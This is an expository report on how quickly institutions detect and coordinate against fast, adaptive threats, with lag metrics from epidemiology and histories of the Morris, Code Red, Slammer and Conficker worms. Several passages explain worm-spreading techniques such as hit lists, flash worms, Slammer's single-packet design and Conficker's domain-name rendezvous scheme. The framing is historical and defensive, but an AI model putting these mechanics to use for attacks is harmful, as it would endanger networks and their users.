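# How fast human institutions detect and organise against new, adaptive threats

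## How response time is measured

A new threat seldom falls to one organisation. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a user's help, can infect thousands of companies at once. An epidemic can cross from one health ministry's jurisdiction into another's, and a bank run can spread to banks with different supervisors. No single body commands the rest, so each must notice that something is wrong, accept that it is serious and agree with the others on what to do. Meanwhile the threat keeps growing, and often changes in response to what they try. Economists, epidemiologists and security researchers have each measured parts of how long separate organisations take to notice a new threat and act together. The question now also applies to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision and work at machine speed.

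### The response lag and its parts

The response lag is the time from a threat's first activity in the world until its growth or harm stops. It has four parts, each starting when the previous one ends. An invented case shows how they work.

Suppose a worm infects its first machine on 1 March. On 13 March a technician at a university sees odd traffic and writes to a mailing list. Nobody with the power to act takes much notice until 19 March, when two security companies and a national agency conclude that the worm is new and dangerous. On 29 March they and several network operators begin to block its traffic. The number of infected machines stops rising on 8 April, and the last large victim finishes cleaning up on 7 June.

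| Part | Runs from | Runs to | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | The threat's first activity | Someone notices that something is wrong | 12 days |
| Recognition lag | Detection | Bodies able to act accept that the threat is new and serious | 6 days |
| Coordination lag | Recognition | Independent organisations take their first joint action | 10 days |
| Containment lag | First joint action | Growth or harm stops | 10 days |

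The response lag is 38 days if measured until growth stops, and 98 if measured until the last large victim is clean. The agency could truthfully report that it and its partners acted within 10 days of recognising the worm, though the technician could reply that they took 16 days from the first warning. These figures describe the same worm and the same people but differ by a factor of almost ten, so a response time means little unless the start and end events are specified.

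In *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), the economist Milton Friedman divided a single government's response to an economic disturbance in much the same way: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. When many organisations are involved, the first interval splits into two, because the person who notices is often not the person who can act. Friedman also pointed out that an automatic reaction, such as tax receipts falling when incomes fall, has no recognition lag. He suspected that the measures governments can take fastest are the slowest to work. A central bank can buy bonds promptly, but the effect takes a long time, while public spending takes a long time to change but then creates jobs almost at once. He called this part of his analysis conjectural. If it holds more widely, time saved on coordination can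 be lost to a longer containment lag.

Public health has done the most to define the start and end points of its response times. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day, and complete seven early response actions within seven more. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines emergence, for a disease new to the area, as the day the first linked patient felt symptoms. For a disease that is always present, emergence is the day cases rose above the usual level by an amount chosen in advance. Detection is the first record of the event in any system. The target doesn't cover the end of the outbreak, so a country can meet it in full while cases are still rising. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked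 Questions* page, later actions are left out because they vary too much from one event to the next.

Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, shows how much the starting event matters. On the dates in a presentation by Mohammed Lamorde (2023), the outbreak emerged on 5 August, health workers detected and reported it on 17 September, and the early response was complete on 26 September. That is nine days from detection and 52 from emergence. (Lamorde's slide puts detection at 46 days; his own dates make it 43.)

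Choosing a different start date can even reverse a comparison. Ribeiro, van Roode and colleagues (2022) studied Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that people catch from camels, in *A framework for measuring timeliness in the outbreak response path*. The first official guidance on preventing infection in hospitals appeared in May 2013, and the first on preventing infection from animals in November 2013. Counted from the first patient, the animal guidance took six months longer. But investigators had identified the infection in humans in August 2012 and found the first signs of it in camels only in August 2013. Counted from those dates, the hospital guidance took about nine months and the animal guidance less than four.

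The date of a threat's first activity is the hardest to establish. Ribeiro and colleagues measured from the first clinical case, although later analysis showed that the disease had emerged earlier. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* dates an outbreak's discovery by the earliest of twelve kinds of event, from a medical visit to the declaration of an epidemic. Its rules also allow a medical visit to mark the outbreak's start, so an outbreak with no recorded date of symptoms could have a detection lag of zero.

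Deciding when an outbreak ends causes similar trouble. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* reports that in 2018 Uganda detected and reported outbreaks faster than the African region as a whole, yet its outbreaks lasted longer. Quick detection may have helped less than one would hope, or the two sets of figures may define the end of an outbreak differently. Bochner and colleagues found that the lack of standard definitions prevents any comparison across published studies. The safest practice is to give every interval separately, so that readers can add up the ones they need. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* does this for a recent outbreak in central Africa, from first symptoms through to cross-border coordination.

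### Why lag matters only relative to growth

Thirty-eight days is long or short only in comparison with the speed of the threat. The doubling time, *T*, is the time in which the number of infected machines, cases or failures doubles in the early phase. A lag of length *L* has room for *L*/*T* doublings, so during it the threat grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

until it runs out of targets.

During a ten-day lag, a threat that doubles every day goes through ten doublings and grows 1,024-fold. If it doubles every hour, the formula allows 240 doublings and gives a 73-digit number, which is more machines than any network has. Starting from one machine, the threat needs only about twenty doublings to reach a million. If a million machines are vulnerable, it therefore takes nearly all of them within about a day, roughly nine days before the lag ends.

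The value of a faster response depends on how quickly the threat grows. If a threat doubles daily, cutting the response lag from ten days to five reduces its growth from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. If it doubles hourly, the same cut achieves nothing, and defenders begin to gain only when the lag falls to about a day. They would have to finish responding within five hours to limit growth to 32-fold.

A larger pool of targets buys little extra time, since the time to exhaust it rises only with the logarithm of its size. For a worm like Code Red, which spread in 2001, *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* (2006) puts that time at about seven hours for 360,000 vulnerable machines. At the same rate of spread, ten times as many machines would add a little over an hour. (Growth slows as uninfected machines become scarce, a feature of the standard epidemic model of worms, so the doubling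 formula fits only the early phase.)

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to find how fast a defence against a computer worm would have to be. They gave every uninfected machine a filter that dropped any message carrying the worm's signature, and varied the reaction time, meaning the time needed to detect the worm, spread the news and switch on the filters. Reacting within two hours to a worm like Code Red kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines. To get the same result, defenders had to react within 18 minutes if the worm probed for victims ten times as fast, and within about two minutes if it probed a hundred times as fast. The simulated defenders did not have to persuade one another of anything, so their recognition and coordination lags were zero. Real organisations would have to fit both lags into the same time limits.

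Epidemics usually double over days, which leaves people time to make decisions. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that confirmed cases in England grew 1.21-fold a day in March 2020, a doubling time of about 3.6 days. A week at that rate multiplies cases by 3.8. When they simulated the same measures a week earlier, cases by 1 June fell from about 158,000 to 41,000, a factor of 3.9. The simulation assumes exponential growth, so some agreement between the two factors is expected. Steinegger, Granell and colleagues (2023), in their study of Spain, *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, state that if early growth is steady, delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

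The number of deaths caused by a week's delay is harder to estimate than the multiplier. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (2025) cites modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000. Arnold and colleagues, who modelled earlier voluntary distancing measures as well as an earlier lockdown, estimated 34,000 fewer deaths.

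Since only the ratio *L*/*T* matters, defenders can also lengthen *T*. One way is throttling, which limits how many new connections a computer may open in a given time. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004) explains that throttling does not end an outbreak but slows it enough for repair and clean-up to catch up. Doubling *T* has the same effect as halving *L*. With a ten-day lag and daily doubling, either change reduces 1,024-fold growth to 32-fold. A throttle that is already in place also works without waiting for people to make a decision. But automatic defences can be dangerous too. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) warned that engineers rely on automatic control for many unstable systems because they diverge too fast for a human operator, and that a badly built controller can do the most damage in these systems.

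### The second clock

So far this section has considered only how threats grow, but many threats also change. Adaptation time is how long an adversary takes to change in response to a countermeasure. It is a second measure, alongside the defenders' lag.

The share of time a threat is under control is *A*/(*A* + *L*), where *A* is the time the adversary needs to get around each block and *L* is the time the defenders need to block each new version. If the defenders need ten days, the defence holds for 80% of the time against an adversary that adapts in forty days, but only 23% against one that adapts in three. Once *A* is shorter than *L*, the threat is at large more than half the time, and each joint action only pauses its growth. Later rounds may go faster because the defenders already accept that the threat is real. But if the adversary learns of a countermeasure while the defenders are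 still preparing it, the new version can be ready first, and the countermeasure will have no effect.

Moore and colleagues consider an extreme case, a worm that rewrites its own code with every copy and needs no human attacker to act during the outbreak. Because no single signature identifies the worm, a filter has to identify each infected machine separately and works no better than a list of blocked addresses. For a worm as fast as Code Red, that shortens the permitted reaction time from two hours to 20 minutes.

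### Three ways of being adaptive

"Adaptive" covers at least three different things, and they test institutions differently.

The people behind worms, intrusions and terrorist attacks can read what defenders announce. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) distinguishes such threats from natural and engineering hazards because an intelligent adversary observes weaknesses and changes plans to suit. According to *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018), attackers may respond to a defence by switching tactics or targets, hiding from it, going around it, attacking it or putting up with it.

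*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a small example of how ordinary forecasting can fail when an attacker adapts to it. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking, avoids the top two because the defenders will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and chooses the third. The two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. Earthquakes, by contrast, don't react to forecasts. The US National Academies similarly criticised the government's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk for modelling terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, however, the defender is safest when the attacker can research every option thoroughly, because some attacks that looked worth trying turn out not to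 be.

A virus adapts by selection. Its copies vary at random, and the variants that a drug, vaccine or test misses leave more descendants. A measure exerts no selection until it is in use, so announcing it in advance does not help the virus adapt. How quickly the virus adapts depends partly on the number of infections in which a useful variant could arise. A long response lag therefore allows more cases, which give the virus more chances to change.

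In a bank run the threat is a crowd of depositors, each deciding separately, based partly on what they expect the others to do. Some will find a rescue reassuring and others will take it as proof that the bank is failing. The crowd can react as fast as news travels, quite possibly before the authorities can agree on a second measure, but its members are not trying to defeat the rescue and may even help it. Friedman thought that businesses confident in a government's ability to reach its goal would behave in ways that made the task much easier. In Spain in 2020, travel fell from 10 March, five days before the national COVID-19 lockdown. Steinegger and colleagues estimate that without this early response, which combined regional closures with people's own caution, Spain would have had about 45,400 deaths in the first wave instead of the reported 27,800.

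The recognition and coordination lags of bank supervisors and health ministries are therefore good evidence of how fast separate institutions can agree, because these institutions face a growing threat and have to convince one another under pressure. The lags are weaker evidence of how fast institutions would respond to an intelligent opponent, because neither a virus nor a crowd of depositors studies the responders in order to outwit them. An opponent who hides on purpose will tend to lengthen the detection lag, and one who reads the responders' announcements can shorten the useful life of every countermeasure. The lags seen in epidemics and bank runs are probably shorter than institutions would achieve against such an opponent, even before allowing for bias in which cases people remember and record.

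## The Morris, Code Red and Slammer worms, 1988–2003

Computer worms show in unusual detail how quickly a threat spreads and how quickly people respond, because networks record much of both to the minute. In 1988 an informal group of programmers cleared the Morris worm from most of the Internet in two days. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

### Morris: two days with nobody in charge

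On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program by Robert T. Morris began to copy itself across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, used mainly by researchers. It got in through flaws in two programs that came with many versions of the Unix operating system: sendmail, which delivers mail, and finger, which gives out details about a machine's users. It also guessed passwords. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an audit for the US Congress, describes an Internet of more than 500 separate networks with no agency responsible for the whole.

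Six days later, people who had fought the worm met to compare notes. Their chronology appears in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). The main entries, in Eastern time, are these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wed 17:00 | Cornell University notices the worm |
| Wed 21:00 | Stanford University and the RAND Corporation notice it |
| Wed 23:28 | Peter Yee sends the first notice that several sites are under attack |
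| Thu 00:00 | The University of California, Berkeley, shuts off the vulnerable programs on its own machines |
| Thu 03:34 | A warning goes out from Harvard |
| Thu 04:48 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory disconnects from the network |
| Thu 06:00 | Berkeley posts a fix for sendmail on public bulletin boards |
| Thu 11:30 | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between the two main defence-funded networks |
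| Thu 15:00 | Los Alamos National Laboratory first receives fixes |
| Fri 00:00 | Berkeley posts a fix for finger |
| Fri 18:00 | The worm is "pretty much eliminated" |

The compilers warned that the exact order of events was hard to establish, and even the time of the Morris worm's release is uncertain. Moore, Shannon and claffy's *Code-Red* (2002) puts it at 18:00, an hour after the recorded sighting at Cornell. On either account, somebody noticed the worm within about three hours.

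They noticed so soon because the worm had a bug. Mark Eichin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose analysis is in the same proceedings, explains that the worm checked for an existing copy of itself on a machine only one time in fifteen, so copies piled up and slowed the machine drastically. Experts told GAO that a slightly better version could have stayed hidden for weeks, so the quick detection was due more to a mistake by the worm's author than to vigilance. Staff at the monitoring centre for MILNET, the military's unclassified network, noticed nothing odd because machines often dropped off the network and the worm's traffic looked routine. They learned of the outbreak from callers early on Thursday.

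Nobody counted the machines that the Morris worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from press reports, which apparently took an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines and applied that rate to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that it had infected between 1,000 and 3,000.

Berkeley distributed the version of Unix that contained the flaws the worm exploited, so its programmers could repair the code themselves. They used a message from NASA's Ames Research Center and phone calls with other sites to work out what the worm was doing. Their sendmail fix was simple enough to read out over the phone, but it repaired only one of the flaws. Livermore installed it on one machine and reconnected that machine as a test, and the worm infected it again.

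Los Alamos received its first fixes nine hours after Berkeley had posted one, and they conflicted. The laboratory had no Unix expert on site, and its staff could not tell which fix would work or who had written it. A false fix could have carried malicious code, and participants at the post-mortem meeting noted that recipients had no way to check.

Disconnecting from the network slowed the response. It was a sensible precaution for a single site because it prevented infection from outside, but the fixes also travelled over the network. According to Eichin, many sites first cut off their mail. This stopped news of the fixes, while the worm kept arriving by other routes. Harvard's warning of 03:34 on Thursday named both flawed programs but took 26 hours to reach MIT, in the same city. By then Berkeley's programmers had found the finger flaw themselves and posted a repair. The Defense Communications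 Agency closed the links to MILNET only after the worm had crossed them, and kept them closed for almost a day. Some sites had still not reconnected nearly a month later.

Midnight on Wednesday, seven hours after Cornell's sighting, is a reasonable point at which to mark recognition, because Berkeley shut off the vulnerable programs then and was able to repair the software. The first shared fix came six hours later, and the worm was mostly gone 36 hours after that. Distributing and installing repairs took nearly three-quarters of those 49 hours. Recognition and coordination were quick by comparison, even though users did not know whom to tell and no site had a plan.

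Luck helped the response. Unix experts happened to be in Berkeley for a workshop that week, and staff at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the original network, reused procedures from a virus hoax the previous May. About 75 researchers and officials met for a post-mortem on 8 November and agreed that an "old boy network" of computer scientists had beaten the worm and that the government had played little part.

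They asked for a permanent coordination centre, a response team, and emergency telephone lines that would work if the network failed. DARPA set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in mid-November 1988, according to GAO, about two weeks after the outbreak. It was probably not fully working by then. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), which officials cleared by telephone on 18 November, still describes the effort as "being initiated". CERT had a core of five people, more than 100 specialists on call and no power to give orders. A DARPA memorandum in the same papers warned that any formal system would have to be at least as efficient as the informal one it replaced.

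CERT took reports of worms, but it could not make people fix their machines. More than a month after the outbreak, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two flaws. In November and December, intruders broke into several sites through a different flaw, even though Berkeley had sent out a fix for it in October. One victim, the Mitre Corporation, had installed that fix on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders found.

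### Code Red: a known flaw and sixteen days of repairs

Delays in installing patches mattered much more in 2001. On 18 June the security company eEye published a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on 12 July. By the next day eEye's analysts had logs of its attacks and were disassembling its code.

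This version spread slowly because its author had mistakenly made every copy work through the same list of supposedly random addresses, so new copies kept trying machines that earlier ones had already tried. At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July a corrected version began to spread. The correction turned a nuisance into an epidemic within a week, though it was not a response to any countermeasure. Owners of vulnerable machines had by then had 23 days to install the patch.

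The new version infected more than 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours, peaking at over 2,000 a minute. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, give its doubling time as 37 minutes. Some network operators blocked web traffic or filtered out messages that matched the worm, which protected parts of the Internet but did not stop the spread. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, when its own code switched it to flooding a White House website with traffic. By then it had found most of the machines it would ever find, according to *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002).

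As in 1988, a defensive measure limited what researchers could learn about the worm. Researchers in San Diego were tracking it through a large block of unused addresses, where almost any incoming message was suspicious. At 16:30 UTC, near the peak, a filter on a campus router blocked outside traffic to those addresses to relieve congestion, and the researchers had to rely on sampled records. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Network Researchers Track the Worldwide Spread of the "Code Red" Worm* (2001) reported the scale of the outbreak on 24 July, five days after it happened.

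Restarting an infected machine removed the worm but left the flaw, so the machine could be reinfected. The worm was due to start spreading again on 1 August, so owners had until then to fix the flaw. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the affected machines each day to see how many had the patch. Despite heavy news coverage of the coming second wave, the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day. It reached 32% before the worm returned and then climbed to 64%. It took sixteen days from the outbreak for most machines to be fixed, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks.

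The warning's effect is less clear than those figures suggest. The second wave spread at about 40% of the earlier rate, and Staniford and colleagues inferred from this that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the machines. The direct survey found that they had repaired only about a third. The survey is probably more accurate, since filters and other network changes could also have slowed the worm. The second wave still infected about 275,000 machines on its first day.

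Many owners may not have known that their machines needed repair. The number of active infections rose at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home, whereas professional web servers normally run day and night. Moore and colleagues suspected that these were office computers running web server software without their users' knowledge. Information also spread unevenly. By 14 August owners had patched about 60% of the infected machines in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Specialists recognised the worm within a day, but several hundred thousand owners had to learn of it separately, and many did so only because of the second outbreak.

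### A forecast of worms too fast for people

A worm could spread much faster than Code Red did. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that an outbreak spends most of its time in the early stages, when few machines are infected. In a population of 300,000 machines, a worm that starts with 10,000 already infected skips thirteen of about eighteen doublings. An attacker could do this by collecting a list of likely targets before the release and having each copy share the list with the next machine it infects. Copies could also divide up the remaining addresses so that they seldom search the same ones twice.

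In simulations, a worm that made 100 probes a second, about ten times Code Red's rate, infected 300,000 machines in under an hour. When it also had a list of 10,000 targets and an efficient search, it needed about fifteen minutes. A worm with a complete list of targets, called a flash worm, could infect most vulnerable servers on the Internet in less than thirty seconds, too fast for any human response.

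The response to worms had changed little since Morris. Thirteen years after DARPA founded CERT, people still identified worms mainly by writing to one another on a few mailing lists. That took hours at best, and an attacker could disable the lists at the same time. Staniford and colleagues proposed a national or international centre, modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with automatic sensors across the Internet and a team of analysts on call. No existing institution had the authority to install such sensors.

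They also described a worm that would hide in ordinary file-sharing traffic. It would spread more slowly but might reach nine million machines in a month. Analysts would have more time to respond if somebody noticed it early.

### Slammer: over in ten minutes

The forecast appeared in August 2002. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A patch had been available for about six months.

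Moore and colleagues estimated that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that rate, a worm would spread from one machine to 75,000, the minimum number Slammer infected, in a little over two minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic had clogged the networks it needed, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

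Slammer had no list of targets, but it spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte message that needed no reply. An infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, and early in the outbreak these machines averaged about 4,000 probes a second. Machines infected with Code Red averaged roughly 11, because the worm had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply before sending its four kilobytes of code.

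Many sites were filtering out Slammer's messages within an hour. That was very fast by the standards of 1988 or 2001, but conditions were nearly ideal. The messages were easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little else of importance, so operators could block the whole channel with little disruption. If Slammer had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because even the earliest of them started long after Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

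Slammer carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything. It did its damage by overloading networks, and the effects included cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that it also disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. According to the paper, if Slammer had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and they might never have found many of the infected machines.

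### How quickly a defence has to react

Slammer outran its defenders by a wide margin, but even Code Red left little time. Moore and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, worked out the limits from a standard model of epidemics. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and let β be the number of victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start of the outbreak. Then

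d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

Each infected machine finds targets at the rate β, but only the fraction 1 − *i* of them are still uninfected, so growth slows late in an outbreak. For a worm that chooses addresses at random,

β = *rN*/2^32

where *r* is the number of probes per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32, about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible Internet addresses. Each probe has a chance of *N*/2^32 of hitting a vulnerable machine.

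In the simulation of Code Red, 360,000 machines were vulnerable and each infected machine made 10 probes a second. That gives an infection rate, β, of about 0.00084 per second. An infected machine therefore takes an average of 1/β, or 1,193 seconds (roughly 20 minutes), to find its first victim.

In the simulations, every probe that reached a vulnerable machine infected it at once. The defence detected each infection after a fixed reaction time, *R*, and every uninfected machine then applied the countermeasure immediately. Moore and colleagues counted infections after 24 hours, which they took as the minimum time specialists would need to develop and distribute a repair. They ran each case at least 100 times and reported the level that 95% of runs stayed below, because a few chance hits early on can make a worm spread much faster than average. With no defence, the average outbreak reached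 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but one in twenty passed 80%.

The first countermeasure was blacklisting, in which machines refuse all messages from addresses known to be infected. An infected machine can then spread the worm only during the reaction time *R*, before the others block it, and in that time it infects β*R* others on average. If *R* is below 20 minutes, that number is less than one, so each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If *R* is above 20 minutes, each generation is at first larger than the last, and the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine even though more addresses are being blocked. With a reaction time of two hours, this happens within a day.

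Content filtering allows more time because defenders need to react only once, to the first infection. One signature then blocks every copy of the worm and stops the spread. In two hours, or six periods of 20 minutes, each machine infected at the start turns into about 400 on average. By chance, a worm may infect a few times that number, but 1% of the vulnerable machines is 3,600, which is roughly why two hours is the limit for keeping infections to 1%.

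Both time limits shrink in proportion as the probe rate rises. The two-hour limit would therefore fall to 12 minutes for a worm making 100 probes a second, and to just over one minute at 1,000. The simulations gave longer limits of 18 minutes and two minutes. *Internet Quarantine* gives the 18-minute figure for keeping infections to 1% in one passage and to 10% in another, and the scaling fits the 10% version better. Slammer averaged 4,000 probes a second, though it had fewer vulnerable machines to find.

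The limits are somewhat too strict for Code Red itself, because the simulated worm grew faster than the real one. Moore and colleagues fitted a rate, β, of 1.6 victims an hour for the real worm, which gives a doubling time (ln 2/β) of about 26 minutes. The simulated worm doubled in about 14 minutes. Real probes sometimes fail, which may explain part of the gap. Published doubling times appear to be values of 1/β, which are longer than the true doubling times. For Code Red, 1/β is about 37 minutes. Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds would be about 6 seconds when calculated as ln 2/β.

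At the observed rate, defenders would have had about 37 minutes for blacklisting and nearly four hours for filtering. That would hardly have helped, because the Code Red outbreak indicated that human administrators could not routinely intervene even within 24 hours.

Even a timely reaction can still fail to contain a worm if some networks take no part. Moore and colleagues tested this by placing about 339,000 of the machines that Code Red had infected on a map of the Internet's networks on 19 July 2001. They then simulated content filters in only some of those networks, with a reaction time of two hours. When 75% of networks filtered their own customers' traffic, a worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. When only the 40 largest networks filtered all traffic passing through them, it infected less than 5%. Large networks carry traffic between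 smaller ones, which makes them a choke point, something the threat depends on that a few organisations can block. The group that later fought the Conficker worm looked for a choke point in the registries of Internet domain names.

Filters at the 100 largest networks could not contain a faster worm. They covered 99.7% of the routes between networks and 98.9% of those between individual vulnerable machines. At 100 probes a second, an infected machine finds a victim every two minutes. If 1.1% of its probes get past the filters, it still finds one about every three hours, which allows nearly 3,000-fold growth in a day. In the simulations, such a worm could infect 18% of vulnerable machines even when the filters reacted in less than a second. An automatic trigger, like those used for stock-market trading halts, would remove the human delay but leave the gaps in coverage. Closing those gaps would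 require far more than 100 organisations to agree before the outbreak began.

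## Conficker and its working group, 2008–2010

Slammer finished spreading before anyone could respond. Conficker, which appeared on 21 November 2008, also spread too fast to stop, but the infected machines then waited for commands from one controller, forming what is called a botnet. A loose group of companies, researchers and Internet administrators set out to block those commands. The group announced itself 83 days after the worm appeared, and four days later came a new version that could get around its efforts. Nobody has publicly identified the worm's author or authors.

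Two long accounts describe the contest. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, writes from inside ICANN, the body that coordinates the Internet's domain names. SRI International, a research institute that took the worm apart, called its versions A, B, B++, C and E, and most of the group used these names. Microsoft called B++ "C" and called C "D". The main dates, in SRI's terms, are these:

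| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2008 | −29 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw |
| 21 November | 0 | Conficker A begins to spread |
| 22 November | 1 | Microsoft issues an alert |
| 29 December | 38 | Conficker B appears |
| 28 January 2009 | 68 | Researchers set up a shared mailing list |
| 3–4 February | 74–75 | Researchers, registries and ICANN meet in Atlanta |
| 12 February | 83 | The group announces itself |
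| 16 February | 87 | SRI receives B++, which has a new update route |
| 4 March | 103 | Researchers identify C, which draws on 50,000 names a day |
| 1 April | 131 | C starts to use its names |
| 7 April | 137 | The author updates machines through a peer-to-peer network |

### A patch, then a worm

Conficker exploited a flaw that other attackers had already found in the part of Windows that shares files and printers. *MS08-067*, Mador, Childs and Misner's retrospective on Microsoft's response, dates the first attacks using the flaw to 17 August 2008. Microsoft noticed them 50 days later, on 6 October. It planned to include a patch in its regular November release, but on 17 October reports of a growing threat persuaded it to hurry, and it published the patch six days later.

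In the first week 409 million systems installed the patch. Uptake ranged from 72% in Japan to 35% in Greater China, where users had reacted badly to a Microsoft anti-piracy programme a few days earlier. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

The University of California, San Diego, was again monitoring a large block of unused addresses, so there is an hourly record of the outbreak. Aben (2009) reports in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* that before the outbreak, at most 3,222 addresses an hour probed for the service that Conficker attacked. The first probe that looked like Conficker's arrived at 01:44 UTC on 21 November. Between 17:00 and 18:00 UTC, the count reached 114,911.

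*New Scientist* gave the rise as 3,000 to 115,000 an hour in fifteen hours, in an article that *How security experts defended against Conficker* quotes at length. That is a 38-fold increase, or 5.3 doublings, which puts the doubling time at a little under three hours. (The Rendon Group attributes the figures to SRI's sensors, but they came from San Diego's.)

The worm must have doubled faster than that at first. Most of the 3,000 addresses belonged to machines with older malicious software, so Conficker started from far fewer machines, and its growth had flattened before the fifteen hours ended. In *Hybrid Epidemics*, Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2014) fitted an epidemic model to the San Diego records. The infection and recovery rates they estimated imply a doubling time of about 90 minutes while vulnerable machines were still plentiful. They counted 430,135 infected addresses on the first day,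 more than Code Red's 359,000 machines.

Conficker spread while sending very little traffic. An infected machine made about eight probes a minute, whereas one with Code Red made about 11 a second. Conficker compensated by also searching the infected machine's own network and the ten next to it, where computers often belonged to the same organisation and had the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues found that 84% of new infections occurred in or beside networks the worm had already entered.

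Detection was nonetheless quick. On the first day, the worm appeared in honeypots, which are computers that researchers leave unprotected to catch malicious software. Microsoft issued an alert the next day, but coordination took more than two months.

### How the worm took orders

Early botnets contacted their controller at a fixed address, so defenders could disable a botnet by blocking that address. According to the security company Symantec, botnet authors began to generate long, changing lists of domain names because blocking them all was impractical.

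Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, reconstructed the method from the worm's code. From 26 November, every machine with Conficker A went through these steps every three hours:

1. It got the date from a well-known website, such as Google or Yahoo.
2. It fed the date into a random number generator. All copies of the worm had the same generator, so on any given day they all produced the same numbers.
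3. It turned the numbers into 250 short strings of letters and gave each one of five endings: .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz.
4. It tried to contact all 250 names. If a website at one of them returned a program, the worm checked the program's signature and ran it if the signature was valid.

Conficker's author could compute each day's list of domain names in advance and had to register only one of them to reach every infected machine that day. Conficker B used different constants and eight domain endings, so the two versions together generated 500 names a day.

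Anyone could register a name, but only the author could sign a program. The author first computed a hash, *M*, which is a fixed-length fingerprint of the program, and encrypted the program with *M* as the key. The author then signed *M* with a secret number, *d*:

signature = *M*^*d* mod *N*

Each copy of the worm contained *N* and a matching public number, *e*, from which it could recover the hash:

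*M* = signature^*e* mod *N*

Conficker decrypted the program with *M* and ran it only if the decrypted program's hash was also *M*. Nobody could produce a signature that passed this test without *d*.

Defenders could therefore register the names first to keep the author from using them, but they could not make the infected machines delete the worm. They pointed the names at servers called sinkholes, which recorded every machine that connected. The defenders had to hold every name on every day because the author needed only one.

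### Sixty-eight days to a mailing list

Defenders had just tried this method on another botnet, and it had failed. In November 2008 Internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company whose servers controlled Srizbi, one of the largest senders of spam. Security companies reported that spam fell by 60–75% for a time, according to a slide presentation by Piscitello. But when Srizbi's machines lost their controllers, they looked for new ones at generated domain names. The security firm FireEye worked out the names and registered them first, but after about two weeks the cost became too much, and Srizbi's authors regained control.

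The effort against Conficker began in the same precarious way. SRI and others, including the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab, had decoded the name list by about a week before Christmas. Within days Rick Wesson of Support Intelligence, a small security company, was buying the names with his own money. After Conficker B appeared, registering all 500 names would cost thousands of dollars a day. A few companies contributed, but Piscitello describes the arrangement as "fundamentally unsustainable".

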